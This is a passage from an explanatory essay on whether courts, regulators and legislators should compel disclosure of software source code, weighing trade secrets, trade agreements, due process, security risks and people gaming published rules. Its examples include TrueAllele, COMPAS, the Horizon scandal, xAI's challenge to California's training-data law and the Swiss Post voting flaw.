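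Another worry is whether the program's validation was independent. Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both had conducted the 36 validation studies in *Pickett*. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six. In 2016, a council of scientific advisers to the US president had said that groups unconnected with the developer should evaluate such programs. This concern supports independent testing at least as much as it supports disclosing source code.

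Adams, who was also Pickett's expert, wanted to run the program as well as read its code. As with the heating program, reading the code would have helped him choose his tests. No independent scientists had tested the same version on samples like the ones from the gun and the mask. If they had, his case for access to the code would have been weaker.

Experts who get access to a program may not review it fully. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a murder case in the Superior Court of New Jersey, defence computer scientists testified that a comprehensive review of STRmix was essential, but the judge observed that none of them had completed one. They had looked at the supporting documents, called them inadequate and stopped there. He admitted the evidence after twelve days of testimony and argument.

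### A secret score at sentencing

At sentencing, defendants have less protection against secret software. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after police connected the car to a shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The program's developer treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could learn how the program weighed his answers and his record. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison.

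In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without COMPAS. The court allowed judges to use such scores if the scores do not determine the sentence. It required reports containing them to carry warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret and that nobody had yet completed a study validating COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

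The first of these reasons is weak because Loomis, like the applicant in the lender example, could confirm that the facts about him were right without learning how they had counted against him. The courts that refused to disclose TrueAllele's code could at least cite validation studies, but the Wisconsin judges allowed the use of a score even though its method was undisclosed and no local study had validated it. A judge who reads the warnings knows to be careful, but not whether a particular score is too high or too low.

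### How an inspection works

Lawyers in patent disputes worked out long ago how to show secret code to an opponent. A model order from the federal court for Northern California, where many technology companies sue each other, is typical. An inspection under such an order goes roughly like this:

1. The judge signs an order that limits who may see the code, usually to outside lawyers, named experts and court staff. The owner can object to an expert, for instance because she works for a competitor.
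2. The owner puts the code on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room at its lawyers' office.
3. The expert visits during office hours. She can search and read the code and take notes, but she cannot copy it onto another device.
4. If she needs part of the code for her report, she asks for a printout. The order limits her to what is reasonably necessary.
5. She files the report under seal, so that the judge and the other side can read it but the public cannot.

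Whether an inspection is useful depends on its terms. Cybergenetics initially wanted Pickett's expert, Adams, to work under video surveillance with a company representative present. He would have had to take notes by hand, surrender them afterwards, and accept automatic liability of $1 million for a breach. The state later dropped some conditions, but it kept the $1 million liability and wanted the defence to buy $3 million of insurance. Adams objected that he could not run the code or email colleagues in other fields for help. The appeal judges could find no other case with terms this strict, and noted that the Northern California order, which protects the secrets of far larger companies, contains no automatic fine.

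Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of code, which shows how slow a review under such terms would have been. He meant this as a reason not to ask for the code, but it is an even better reason to let experts analyse it with software. After the ruling, the defence teams in two TrueAllele cases first learned that they would get a read-only iPad, a pen and some paper. They later won a copy that they could run and test, according to The Markup.

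Examining source code is expensive even under a reasonable court order. The engineers who read Toyota's code for *Bookout* needed more than a year, and their clients were suing a rich company for damages. A public defender usually has one expert and many other clients.

AI tools could cut the cost of examining source code, but many protective orders predate them. Zeidman (2026) complained in *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* that parties with weak cases were using old orders to gain an unfair advantage. Zeidman is an expert witness in copyright and trade secret disputes, and the problem is likely to be worse for a defendant with less money than the parties in those cases. Most of the strongest AI models run on their developers' computers, so an expert cannot use them from a machine without internet access, and the code's owner would not want another company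 to receive it anyway. A judge could deal with both problems by allowing the expert to install an open-weight model on the isolated computer and use it to search the code there.

### Who has to show that the program works

Courts in England presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A defendant who wants to challenge a program must first overcome that presumption. Previously, a 1984 statute required anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that the computer had been working properly. Computer Weekly reports that Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the presumption.

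The presumption badly harmed defendants in the Post Office cases. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the person who ran the branch for theft or false accounting. Faults in the system led to more than 900 wrongful convictions, according to Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*. Defendants needed evidence that Horizon had gone wrong to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of it.

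A group of branch managers finally proved their point in a civil case in 2019. Their expert relied heavily on Fujitsu's log of known errors and its records of support calls, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. For a system of that size, a list of faults its engineers had already found was probably a better place to start than millions of lines of code. For the same reason, the New Jersey judges were right to include bug reports and change logs in their order.

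The British government consulted on the presumption that computer evidence is correct from January to April 2025. According to EWI's *Call for evidence*, it wanted any reform to cover only evidence generated by software, including AI. The reform would therefore apply to a shortfall calculated by an accounting program but not to a text message saved on a phone. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports that the government also worried that making prosecutors prove every device worked would slow trials. The presumption was still in force after the consultation, when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform.

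Under a rule that US federal courts have been considering, the party relying on a machine's output would instead have to show that it was reliable, as Stone explains in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*. The proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers the output without an expert. It would extend the standard that expert witnesses must already meet under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Rule 707 would not require source code, and it would have made little difference to Pickett, since Perlin testified as an expert.

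The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for revision and further study, as Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, and the committee planned a small conference on it for autumn 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that even if some version succeeds, it is more than three years from taking effect.

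### Injury claims in the EU

The EU has gone further for people injured by products. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier when the maker has the evidence.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The judge must take trade secrets into account and can restrict who sees the material. Under Article 10, if the maker does not comply with the order, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

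Suppose a woman buys a robot mower in 2027 and it runs over her foot. The manual says the mower stops for obstacles, but a neighbour's video shows that it didn't slow down. She doesn't know whether the cause was a sensor, a line of code or a model that hadn't learned to recognise feet well. Without the new rules, she might have to pay an expert to take the mower apart and guess at the cause.

The video, the manual and her medical records let her ask the court for the mower's event log, the maker's safety tests and, if those aren't enough, the software that detects obstacles. The maker objects that the software is secret, so the judge lets only her lawyer and one expert see it, and the code is never made public. If the expert finds that the mower failed to respond to its front sensor on wet grass, she has proved the defect. If the maker refuses to hand anything over, the court presumes that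 the mower was defective. It can also presume that the defect caused her injury, because a crushed foot is the kind of harm to expect from a mower that fails to stop.

Even if the maker discloses everything, nobody may be able to explain what the mower did, for example because the fault lies in a model's weights. Article 10 also lets the court presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

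The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not a refused loan or benefit. A company that considers its software worth more than the damages can also keep its code secret by defying the order, losing the case and paying. The woman gets her compensation, but other owners of the same model don't find out whether their mowers have the same fault.

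## Trade secrets, trade agreements and compelled disclosure

A company that would rather lose a lawsuit than show its code must think the secret is worth a good deal. The usual argument for letting companies keep such secrets has four steps:

1. Software is expensive to write and cheap to copy.
2. Developers invest in it because they expect to keep their methods from competitors.
3. Forced disclosure destroys the secrecy.
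4. Therefore, if the law forces disclosure, companies will build less.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) opens with a version of this. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is trying to stop California from making it describe its training data. It argues that companies are unlikely to spend heavily on new products if they can't protect the methods behind them, whether they make fertilizers, aeroplane parts or AI.

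Hardly anyone disputes that trade secrecy can protect what copyright and patents leave exposed. Copyright stops a competitor from copying code word for word, but it doesn't cover the method, so someone who had read the code could write a different program that worked the same way. A patent can cover a method, but the inventor has to publish it.

The second step is true of only some developers. A company that sells a single program to crime laboratories may depend entirely on its method. A contractor hired to write a benefits program gets paid whether or not a rival later reads the code. Spain's Supreme Court gave little weight to the state's copyright in BOSCO because the state wasn't competing with anyone. Whether the third step is true depends on who receives the code.

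### What trade-secret law protects

In US law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register it, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) notes that specific details such as a recipe are easier to claim as trade secrets than general descriptions, which give competitors less to copy.

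Trade secret protection is narrower than ordinary ownership. The law forbids people to get the secret by improper means, such as theft or breaking a promise of confidentiality, but a competitor may discover the same method independently, or buy the product and take it apart. Companies often share secrets with employees and suppliers, and the information stays protected because the recipients have agreed not to pass it on.

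If the company that supplies the heating agency's software shows its code to a state auditor under a confidentiality agreement, the code remains a trade secret. If the auditor then sells a copy to a competitor who knows where it came from, the supplier can sue both and ask a judge to stop the competitor from using it. But if a law makes the agency publish the code, every competitor can read it and use the method, and the supplier no longer has a trade secret to enforce. If the auditor leaks the code onto the internet, that can also end its secrecy, though the supplier could still sue the auditor for money.

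So the third step holds for publication, but confidential disclosure only creates a risk of leaks. US trade-secret law relies on this difference. Since 2016 it has protected people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime.

### Weights, data and the code around them

The most valuable secrets in machine learning are usually not in the source code. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that AI companies depend heavily on secrecy because copyright and patents offer them limited protection. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, such as a general description of a new algorithm. Progress also comes largely from better data, more computing and practical know-how, which are hard to define in a patent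 application.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. With only the training code, they would still have to assemble the data and pay for the computing. xAI published the weights and some of the code of an early model, Grok-1, in March 2024, but it is now in court to protect details about its training data. Handing over source code therefore tends to harm an AI company less than it would harm the maker of a conventional program, and it also tends to be less useful to the outsider who receives it.

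Secrecy can fail even if nobody discloses anything. Musser describes how a competitor can send a model many inputs and train a cheaper model on the outputs, a technique called distillation. Companies cite this as a reason to guard everything else more closely, but it also means hiding the code gives less protection than the four-step argument assumes.

### Has disclosure harmed a vendor?

The fourth step is a prediction, with little evidence to test it. Draeger had to let reviewers read the Alcotest's code, and New Jersey kept using the device. Cybergenetics has let defence experts inspect TrueAllele, and courts keep admitting its results. Neither company seems to have lost business to a competitor that learned its methods this way. But such reviews have been few, nearly all took place under strict conditions, and a vendor might never find out that a competitor had benefited.

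Confidential material does leak. In 2004, part of the source code of Windows 2000 appeared online, and investigators traced the leak to a company that Microsoft had licensed to use the code. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA language model. Within about a week, someone had posted them for anyone to download.

Neither leak did obvious commercial damage. Microsoft's customers kept buying Windows, and Meta released LLaMA's successor openly a few months later. But Meta earns its money from advertising, and Windows users have many other reasons to stay. A small company with one product could lose far more. Regulators who want access to code or weights therefore have good reason to limit the number of copies, and to inspect weights on the owner's computers where they can.

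### Secrets in criminal trials

Some US courts recognize a trade-secret privilege, which lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it from evidence altogether. In California, the owner can refuse to disclose the secret unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or cause some other injustice. In 2015 a California appeals court relied on the privilege to keep TrueAllele's source code from Martell Chubbs, whom prosecutors had charged with a murder committed in 1977.

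In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that there should be no trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. Ending the privilege would not require publishing the code, because a protective order can let the defendant's expert read it while keeping it from competitors. The privilege keeps it from the defendant as well, which gives the owner more protection than trade-secret law does. That law punishes people who steal secrets or betray confidences, and a defendant who obtains code through a subpoena has done neither. Criminal defendants are also unlikely to become the owner's competitors.

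Wexler also compares the privilege with others, such as attorney-client privilege. Clients might not speak frankly without that protection, so the evidence might never exist. She argues that software companies would keep writing software without a privilege, because a protective order already guards against the loss they fear.

A vendor might reply that the few people qualified to review its code often work for its competitors. A judge can exclude those experts, though the defendant may then struggle to find another. If the privilege ended, a defendant would still have to persuade the judge that the code was relevant, but the judge could no longer refuse simply because it was secret. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a 2021 bill in Congress, would have ended the privilege for algorithms used in criminal proceedings, but it did not become law.

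### Judging results instead

Opponents of compulsory disclosure often say that the law should judge what a system does, not how it works. Joshua New and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, make this case in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (2018). They want regulators to ask whether a system caused harm and whether the organisation using it had adequate controls. These controls, which include bias tests and error analysis, let the operator check that the system works as intended and find and correct harmful results. An operator that caused harm by accident despite good controls would face little or no penalty, while a negligent one would face a larger fine.

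Under this approach, a regulator would check a sample of the heating agency's refusals against the statute and ask how the agency tests its program. It could fine the agency and order it to pay the households it had wrongly refused, without anyone reading the source code. The same rule would work whether a written program, a learned model or a clerk made the decisions. Musser, who is not arguing for secrecy, also advises legislators to consider numerical performance standards, partly because companies can meet them without disclosing their trade secrets.

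However, a performance standard requires agreement about what counts as good performance. Musser recalls ProPublica's 2016 report that, among defendants who did not reoffend, a program had wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people. Computer scientists then showed that if reoffending rates differ between groups, no program can satisfy several common measures of fairness at once. This complicated the seemingly obvious remedy of requiring such programs to be fair. Legislators turned to disclosure partly because they couldn't settle on a standard.

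Test results can also mislead, as they did when Volkswagen rigged its emissions tests. That case is a better argument against relying on tests the maker can anticipate than for reading code. Researchers first exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road, which is the kind of evidence New and Castro favour. Code is more useful where no one can measure the right answer, as with TrueAllele's likelihood ratios, or where the regulator has to decide whether a fault was careless or deliberate.

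### Source code in trade agreements

Even if a legislature rejects these arguments, its country may have promised other countries not to require source code. Many recent trade agreements restrict such requirements, largely because exporters feared that governments would demand code as a condition of market access and pass it to domestic competitors.

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) includes Japan, Canada, Australia and, since 2024, the UK. Under Article 14.17, no member may require "the transfer of, or access to, source code" belonging to a person from another member as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The article covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It allows governments to require changes to code that breaks the law, and lets companies agree to disclosure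 in contracts. Apart from a provision on patents, it has no express exception for courts or regulators. A regulator would have to argue that its demand for source code was not a condition of sale, or rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

Article 19.16 of the agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, protects source code whether or not the software is mass-market, and also protects algorithms expressed in source code. But its second paragraph lets a regulator or court obtain either "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The regulator or court must protect the material against unauthorised disclosure, and under a footnote, handing it over does not harm its status as a trade secret.

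The exception clearly covers a regulator that has opened a case about one hiring program. It is less clear whether it covers a law that makes every vendor of hiring software submit its code for inspection before sale. If "specific" describes only "investigation", the word "inspection" may allow routine checks. If it describes the whole list, each inspection probably needs its own reason. The exception mentions only regulators and judicial authorities, so a law giving independent auditors access might have to route it through a regulator. The exception does not cover publication. In a 2021 study for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, the legal scholar Kristina Irion warned that clauses of this kind could hinder outside scrutiny of AI.

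These clauses restrict governments less than critics sometimes suggest. Neither agreement's digital trade chapter applies to government procurement, so the heating agency can make access to the code a condition of its contract. Neither article mentions weights, and because nobody writes weights as instructions, the articles may not cover a demand for them.

The US used to be a leading advocate of such clauses, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for them in World Trade Organization talks on electronic commerce. The US trade representative's office said that many countries were rethinking their approach to data and source code, and that trade rules shouldn't settle the question for them. Senator Ron Wyden called the decision a win for China, while Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics of large technology companies welcomed it. The text negotiators settled on in July 2024 had no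 source-code clause.

Recent trade agreements have again restricted demands for source code. Malaysia agreed not to make American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business there, in a trade agreement with the US signed in October 2025. The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, signed in May 2025 and in force since February 2026, also restricts such demands, but it lets regulators and bodies that assess products examine the code before or after sale, including to check for discrimination. This allows much more room for routine audits than the USMCA does.

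### xAI against California

California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. Companies do not have to publish the data itself, but the law has no exemption for trade secrets.

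xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this can cover trade secrets. Pesticide companies had given a federal agency confidential data to get their products approved. Where the law had promised secrecy, the agency could not use the data to approve competitors' products without compensating the companies. Musser knows of only one case in which a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas.

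xAI's main argument is that a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out, so publication takes all of it. Its fallback is a test in which judges weigh the owner's economic loss, what investors could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. xAI says that competitors who learned its sources would rush to acquire the same data, and that it began work in early 2023, months before anyone introduced the bill. It adds that consumers care how well a model works, and can learn little about that from the size of a dataset.

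Hattingh doubts that a summary would reveal anything so valuable. A company can say that it filters its data without explaining how. An AI company in 2023 also couldn't safely assume that regulators would leave a new industry alone, especially in California, which already requires disclosures about cleaning products and cookware. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published summaries, and xAI says that its own reveals no secrets. But xAI fears that California will call its summary inadequate and demand more, and it complains that the law doesn't make clear whether 100 words would be enough or 100 pages would be needed.

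xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It wants judges to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling reason for the law and a close fit between the two. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with X, Musk's social network, against a California law that made platforms report how they moderated content.

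California replies that its law requires only facts about a product. In support, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups compare the summaries to ingredient labels. They point out that the law does not require source code and that xAI can choose its own words. They argue that the law X defeated was different because it would have made platforms reveal their views on contested political subjects. They also note that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets.

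On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports the company's argument that California had put forward only one interest, "consumer curiosity", and that the judge accepted this was not enough but then speculated that the state might find a better one.

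The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

The two claims threaten different kinds of law. A win for xAI under strict scrutiny could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The property claim depends more on what a law demands. xAI can leave its secrets out of a summary, but a company ordered to publish its source code could not keep its secrets out of the code, so its property claim would be much stronger than xAI's.

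The Supreme Court may take up both questions in a case about drug prices. The Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report pricing data, some of which the state can publish. The industry group PhRMA (2026) has asked the justices to decide, among other things, whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay protected. In June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's view on whether to hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

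Legislators can reduce the risk in the meantime. Hattingh suggests that confidential disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest in training data. Musser advises lawmakers who want the option of publishing what companies submit not to promise secrecy, and to let companies claim compensation through arbitration. The pesticide law that the Supreme Court let stand in *Monsanto* gave companies a way to claim compensation, which the Massachusetts tobacco law lacked. With such a process in place, a state that thought publication important enough could require it and compensate companies for the loss of their trade secrets.

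## Security and gaming: does published code help the wrong people?

A state that publishes a company's code can compensate the company, but money doesn't solve the problem if publication lets criminals into a database or helps cheats avoid an audit. People often conflate these two objections. The security objection is that attackers will read the code, find a flaw and make the system do something its owner never intended. The gaming objection is that people will learn the rule and adjust their answers to it, while the system works as designed.

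The security and gaming objections concern different information. An attacker trying to break into the heating agency's servers wants the code and gains little from a plain-language account of the income rules. A claimant who wants to get round the fraud check needs only the rule, whether it is published as code or described in plain language. The agency could therefore reduce the security risk by describing its rules and keeping the code private, but that would do nothing about gaming. Once programmers repair a security flaw, the code can stay public, but a rule that people game may have no fault to repair.

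### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system except the key. An army can change a key quickly after a capture, but replacing the design is slow, and too many soldiers know the design to keep it secret. Cryptographers still follow this principle, and they distrust a cipher whose designer won't reveal how it works.

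Few real systems meet Kerckhoffs's standard, under which publishing government software would give attackers nothing useful. The principle is a design goal and doesn't show that any particular program meets it. The core of a cipher may take a few hundred lines of code, while a benefits system may have hundreds of thousands, along with outdated libraries and perhaps a password left in a file. Spain's cryptology centre was worried about hidden flaws when it opposed releasing BOSCO's code.

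The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in 2002 that, under idealised conditions, secrecy makes no difference to how quickly attackers find flaws. The longer people test a large program, the fewer flaws remain and the longer it takes to find the next one. In his model, after t hours of testing, an attacker finds flaws at a rate of about k/t per hour, where k depends on the program. Suppose testers have spent 10,000 hours on published code, so the rate is k/10,000. If the code had been secret, and secrecy made everyone five times slower, the same testing would have achieved only as much as 2,000 hours on published code. More flaws would remain, and an attacker working at full speed would find them at a rate of k/2,000. But secrecy also makes the attacker five times slower, so the rate is again k/10,000.

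The conditions rarely hold exactly. A builder's own programmers can read the code whether or not it is public, so secrecy slows only outsiders, who include attackers and independent reviewers. Publication helps most where the builder's checks are poor and well-meaning outsiders are willing to look. Few volunteers will review the code for a county's benefits program, but more will review election software.

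### Swiss Post's voting system

Swiss Post provides an internet voting system to several Swiss cantons. In February 2019 it published the source code of a new version, written by the Spanish company Scytl, as federal rules required. Readers had to register and accept conditions on how they reported flaws, but copies soon circulated without those conditions. Swiss Post also invited people to attack a running copy of the system for four weeks. About 3,200 signed up, and none broke in.

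On 12 March three researchers, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, reported a much more serious problem they had found by reading the code. To prevent anyone from matching a ballot to a voter, several computers in turn shuffle the encrypted ballots and encrypt them again. Someone who controlled one of these computers could use the shuffle to swap in other ballots, so each computer must supply a mathematical proof that the votes are unchanged, without revealing how it mixed them.

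The proof relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The computer fixes a number at the start and can reveal it later but not change it. In the simplest form, it commits to a number m by choosing a random number r and publishing

C = g^m · h^r

where g and h are public values. To open the envelope, it reveals m and r, and anyone can recalculate C. It can cheat only if it knows a secret number x for which h = g^x. In that case C equals g^(m + x·r), and many different pairs of m and r give the same exponent. If x is 2, m is 5 and r is 3, the exponent is 11. The pair m = 1 and r = 5 also gives 11, so the computer can claim that it had committed to 1 all along.

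Scytl's code let the shuffling computer generate the public values itself, so it could also have the secret. With the secret, it could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed the checks. According to Swiss Post, this error had already been found in 2017, but Scytl had not fully corrected it, and later reviews missed the omission. New South Wales, which was using Scytl's software in a state election that same month, confirmed that its system had the flaw too.

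Swiss Post pointed out that an attacker would have needed control of its computers and help from insiders. That was a fair reply to anyone who feared outside hackers, but it also shows why publication was worthwhile. Voters were supposed to be able to rely on the proof instead of trusting the people running the election, and the flaw prevented that.

Researchers found further errors that month, including one in the older version that four cantons were already using. Swiss Post withdrew that version before the votes in May and abandoned it in July. In 2023, cantons began using a rebuilt system, whose code is also public.

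Swiss Post now pays people who report flaws. Its *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) covers three months and 103 reports. The company accepted five, all of low severity, rejected 84 and was still reviewing the rest. None concerned the cryptography, and the rewards came to €4,500. One of the five reports was about an access token, a kind of password, that someone had left in a public file. Publication had created that risk, but outsiders could not reach the server the token unlocked, and Swiss Post found no sign of misuse.

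A quiet three months is weak evidence that the system is sound, because it took specialists in a narrow branch of cryptography to recognise the 2019 flaw. Public review also takes staff time. Swiss Post had to reject about 17 reports for every one it accepted.

### Open code and AI

AI models can now do much of the searching for security flaws that experts used to do by hand. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes an automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux operating system and wrote patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270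 per flaw.

The best-known case so far is PHP, an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let a stranger run code on almost any server using the language. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, the security firm Calif found the first in August with the help of an OpenAI model, during an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP's source code, and a team at Google-owned Wiz independently found both a few weeks later. The flaws were more than a decade old. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers had noticed worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but did not think anyone could exploit them, so the maintainers left them alone.

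Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, before a patch was ready (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked yet (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). On 28 October, however, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. By December, the damage was limited enough for Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, to ask whether the security industry had overreacted.

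Open code helped the defenders here, since two friendly teams found the flaws by studying it, but a hostile team could have done the same. Calif used only generally available models, although it thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI expects similar discoveries to increase sharply.

PHP was hard to protect because a huge number of people had to install the fix, and many were running outdated versions. A patch to public code also shows attackers where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, which leaves less time to prepare in secret.

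A government that runs its own benefits program is in a much easier position, because it has one system to repair and can do so before publishing the corrected code. It can also use AI to search the code for flaws before first releasing it, but people still have to check the results, which takes longer than producing them. In six months, Anthropic's models flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws in important software projects, and people had reviewed only about 6,000. An attacker doesn't have to check them all, because one working flaw is enough.

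### Closing the code

Some organisations have responded to AI by hiding their code. In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes appointment-booking software, stopped publishing its main program's code after five years. Pumfleet compared publishing code to giving attackers the plans of a vault in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. The makers of Discourse, which is forum software, decided to keep their code open. In the discussion under *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source*, a user objected that closing code does not fix its undiscovered flaws and stops the community from helping.

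NHS England, which oversees the English health service, told staff to make all its code repositories private by default from 11 May, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). The trade magazine HSJ linked the decision to a warning from researchers with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find flaws in software used across the NHS. One of those researchers said restricting the code "will not improve security".

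Three days after the NHS deadline, the British government's digital service gave departments the opposite advice in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which recommends keeping code open by default. Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, observes that the guidance doesn't mention the NHS by name. The service accepts that source code gives attackers an advantage, which AI may increase, but considers this modest compared with the danger from weak systems and slow repairs. A department that wants an exception must state who the attacker is, what publication would add and how the harm would occur. Closing code that has already been public may achieve little, since others may have copies.

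AI also weakens the protection that secrecy gives. Attackers have always been able to probe a running service or study a compiled program, and AI models make both quicker. The effect depends on where the program runs. Anyone who buys a car or a breath tester gets a compiled copy of its software to study, so hiding the source code protects these products less than it once did. Secrecy still slows down attacks on the heating agency's program, because it runs on the agency's own computers and outsiders can only send it inputs.

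An obscure program may have some further protection. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that language models do best on material resembling their training data, such as widely used open-source software. A county's benefits code is unlikely to resemble that data as closely. But this also makes the county's own AI searches for flaws less reliable, and a county that relies on obscurity may put off needed repairs.

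The security objection to publishing code is therefore strongest when the system holds sensitive data and its owner is slow to fix flaws. Even then, it is a weak reason to withhold the code from a regulator or a court's expert, who can read it on an isolated computer.

### The audit threshold

Suppose the tax office audits every return with deductions above $10,000 and no others, and then publishes the rule. A woman who is entitled to deduct $4,000 but willing to cheat can now claim $9,900, knowing she won't be audited. At a tax rate of 25%, the extra $5,900 saves her $1,475.

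Some honest people will change their returns too. A man entitled to deduct $10,400 pays $125 more in tax if he reports $9,900 instead. He will accept that loss if avoiding an audit is worth $300 to him in time and worry.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, analysed this kind of behaviour as a game. The decision-maker moves first by publishing a rule, and each person then decides whether to change what the rule takes into account. In simplified form, someone whose true features are x will present features y instead if

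b · [f(y) − f(x)] > c(x, y)

Here f is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one, b is what the favourable decision is worth to the person, and c is the cost of changing from x to y. For the honest man, b is $300 and c is a quarter of the deductions he gives up. He will report $9,900 if he is entitled to less than $11,100, because at $11,100 he would give up $1,200 of deductions, which would cost him $300. If he is entitled to more than that, he would rather face the audit.

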